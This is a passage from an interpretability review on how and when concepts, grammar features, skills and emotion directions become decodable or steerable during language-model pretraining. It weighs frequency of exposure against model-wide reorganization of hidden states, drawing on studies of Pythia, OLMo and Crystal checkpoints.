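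Whether features form in clusters also depends on how we measure training time. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that the number of new features per step falls about 40-fold over Pythia's first 1,000 steps and a further tenfold by the end. But the period after step 1,000 is 142 times as long as the period before it, so more features could form in the later period even at the lower rate.

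### When a shared shift looks like learning

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, found that features appeared much later in Pythia-12B's training. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the final checkpoint's hidden states for exam questions, then recorded which of its features were active on hidden states from earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% were active in the first 1,000 steps. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps and exceeded 99% by the end.

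The model is unlikely to have lost a third of its concepts and then regained them. The autoencoder's directions come from the final model, so a feature can be inactive at an earlier checkpoint because the same information lies along another direction. A probe trained at that checkpoint might still find that information. The jumps may therefore reflect when the hidden states moved towards their final coordinates. This shift would activate many features at once, even if the model had learned the concepts at different times.

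Features for physics, mathematics and law were active from the first steps, while those for history, biology and chemistry stayed at zero until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that numerical, symbolic and formal language is common in the training text. That would fit the view that timing follows exposure, but they did not count how often each subject occurs. Because the dictionary comes from the final model, an early match could also be accidental.

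### Phases in the overall geometry

The geometry of the hidden states as a whole also changes in phases. Li and colleagues tracked it with the effective rank, which is roughly the number of dimensions the hidden states use. If p(i) is the share of the variance along the i-th main direction, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p(i) · ln p(i))

Four directions with equal variance give an effective rank of 4. If one of them has 70% of the variance and the others have 10% each, the effective rank is 2.6.

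In Pythia and OLMo 2, the effective rank drops while the learning rate is still warming up, then grows two- to threefold and later shrinks. The pattern is similar in all layers. As the rank grows, the models' predictions increasingly match the statistics of short word sequences in the training data. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, improves mainly during the final contraction.

A shift on this scale could affect many probe scores at once, but it could also result from differences in exposure. Li and colleagues reproduced the phases in a small linear model with a softmax, which had fewer dimensions than classes and was trained with some classes more common than others. The common classes separated first, and the effective rank grew as the model became more confident about them. The rare classes separated later and mostly reused the dominant directions, which lowered the rank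 again. When all classes were equally common, the final contraction did not occur.

In this small model, a model-wide phase results from many classes being learned in order of frequency. Phases in the overall geometry are therefore not evidence against exposure determining when individual concepts become decodable. When squared error replaced the softmax loss, the effective rank rose and levelled off without contracting, so the contraction also depends on the loss.

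The overall geometry is also only loosely connected to any one concept. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from Pythia-1B's hidden states, accuracy on a science quiz stayed almost the same, at 85% compared with 84%. When they kept only those ten, it fell to 23%. A large change in the highest-variance directions could therefore leave most of the information the model uses intact.

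### Seven kinds of harm

The clearest case of synchronized change comes from Maruyama and Pace, whose probes for harmful prompts already scored above 0.9 at step 0 of Olmo 3. They computed the average hidden state for each of seven categories of harmful prompt and for harmless prompts at 39 checkpoints. All eight averages changed substantially at the same few points in training and little in between. The scatter of prompts around each average also shrank along nearly identical curves. Maruyama and Pace attribute most of the change to model-wide shifts and little to learning about particular kinds of harm.

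The method produces some of this synchrony by itself. Every harmfulness direction starts at the same harmless average, so all seven directions change whenever that average moves. The interval from step 100,000 to step 200,000 is also ten times as long as the one before it, so every category is likely to move further during it. Researchers could test for a genuine shared shift by subtracting the average of all prompts at each checkpoint and dividing each movement by the number of steps in the interval.

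The probe scores were less synchronized than the averages. On test prompts with different vocabulary, violence and privacy reached high scores earlier than other categories. The score for the truthfulness direction started low and improved gradually. A model-wide shift may have moved all the averages together, but the concepts did not all become decodable at the same time.

### Grammar features and skills in sequence

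Evidence for a staggered order comes from studies of what the model uses. For *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut estimated how much each feature helps the model choose the right verb form. They approximated how far the log-odds of the right form over the wrong one would fall if the feature were zero, then compared this effect across three checkpoints of Pythia-1B:

share at one checkpoint = |effect there| / sum of |effect| over the three checkpoints

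| Feature | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed about level. The last two features gained most of their importance after 4 billion tokens. The three checkpoints date this only roughly, since the preposition feature could have become important at any point between 4 and 286 billion tokens. It may also have been decodable long before the model used it for agreement.

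The same study found that changes were more spread out in OLMo-1B. Accuracy and hidden states changed at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens, and the hidden states kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, long after accuracy had mostly levelled off. A single turning point may therefore be more typical of Pythia than of language models in general.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills emerge in a similar order in different models and that combined skills emerge after the skills they combine. It uses 91 small tasks and records the first checkpoint at which a model's accuracy on each task exceeds a fixed threshold. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64. Copying came first, followed by many simple string operations, and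 multistep arithmetic came late.

The number of direct examples of each task would not predict this order well. One combined task is to turn "run" into "RUNNING", a pairing that is rare in ordinary text. A model probably has to learn the "-ing" form and capitalization first, and both are much more common. Models trained on different mixtures of text and code learn the tasks in a similar order, which also suggests that difficulty and prerequisites matter alongside frequency.

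The choice of threshold may account for part of the agreement between models. The order was consistent with fixed thresholds but not when each task's threshold was a fraction of the model's best score. Suppose two tasks start to improve at the same step and follow curves of the same shape, but one levels off at 100% accuracy and the other at 55%. The first passes 50% accuracy halfway through its rise, and the second after 91% of its rise. Hard tasks could therefore come late in every model even if all tasks started to improve at the same time.

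These are also tests of output, and their checkpoints are too far apart to show a cluster in the first few billion tokens, so they do not contradict the crosscoder timelines.

### Emotions that become steerable at different times

In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tracked six emotions across the training of Crystal, a 7-billion-parameter model from LLM360. At each checkpoint, they extracted a direction from the differences between hidden states for scenarios with different emotions, such as anger and sadness. They added this direction to the hidden states as the model generated text, and ChatGPT rated how strongly the text expressed the emotion.

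Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Fear also became steerable relatively early. Sadness, surprise and disgust followed later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training. The model could express anger when prompted to, well before adding the anger direction had a notable effect.

This order is staggered, but She and colleagues did not compare it with how often each emotion occurs in the training data. A model has probably been trained on enough angry text well before two thirds of its training is over. A more likely explanation is that the intervention had the same strength at every checkpoint and for every emotion. If the hidden states grew or shrank during training, the same addition would be relatively stronger at some checkpoints than at others. She and colleagues also fine-tuned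 every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it, so the dates depend partly on how well each checkpoint responded to the fine-tuning.

The point in training when steering with a concept direction starts to work may also differ from the point when a probe can decode the concept, because the model may use only a small part of what a probe can read. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) splits the hidden states of seven models into components and searches for a small selection that preserves a given ability. Preserving the predictions of a separately trained readout typically took 83% of the components, counting partial weights, while preserving the model's own predictions took 7%. A reorganization of the hidden states could therefore change what a probe can decode without much effect on what the model does,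 or the reverse.

### Common concepts and rare facts

The two patterns conflict less than they seem to, because they involve different periods of training and kinds of concept. The clustered onsets in the crosscoder timelines fall within Pythia's first few billion tokens and mostly involve common features. The frequency thresholds come from OLMo checkpoints after 41 billion tokens and involve facts that may occur only once in millions of tokens.

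A simple rule would produce both patterns. Under it, a concept becomes linear when the model has seen N examples of it or when the shared change occurs, whichever is later. The table assumes that the shared change occurs at 2 billion tokens and that N is 1,000, the threshold for facts in OLMo-7B.

| One example every | 1,000 examples reached after | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 2 billion tokens |
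| 100,000 tokens | 100 million tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| 1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
| 41 million tokens | 41 billion tokens | 41 billion tokens |
| 1 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |

Under our rough rule, anything that appears more than once per 2 million tokens is learned around the time of the shared change, and anything rarer is learned at a time that depends on its frequency. The threshold for grammar or word meaning could be very different from the one for facts. The rule also needs an exception for combined skills, which can't be learned until all their parts have been. The theory that models learn the patterns with the largest singular values first could also explain a staggered order, since that order would depend on how words and contexts are distributed as well as on counts.

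The rule doesn't identify what causes the shared change. In Pythia, the change happens close to two events that could explain it, the end of the learning-rate warmup at step 1,430 and the point where the model moves beyond the statistics of single words and word pairs. Ge and colleagues favour the second explanation. They propose that the model first fits these statistics with few distinct features, then forms most of its features once fitting them further brings little improvement. If so, the shared change would itself depend on exposure to word pairs in general, rather than to examples of any one concept.

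Researchers could test whether timing follows exposure or model-wide reorganization by training a small model separately on three versions of the same text: one unaltered, one with ten times as many sentences about a rare relation, and one that withholds sentences about that relation until well after the reorganization. If only the number of examples matters, the relation should become linear about ten times sooner with the second version, and the third should require as many examples as the first. If the reorganization is also necessary, the relation should not become linear before it, even with the extra sentences. If the reorganized model learns new relations more easily, the third version should require fewer examples than the first.

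Existing data provide only slight evidence about the third version. *LMEnt* (2025) counted how often facts appeared in successive intervals of 20,000 training steps and recorded which ones the model learned or forgot. The model recalled frequent facts more easily, but frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned and retained. When a fact first appears in training may also affect this.
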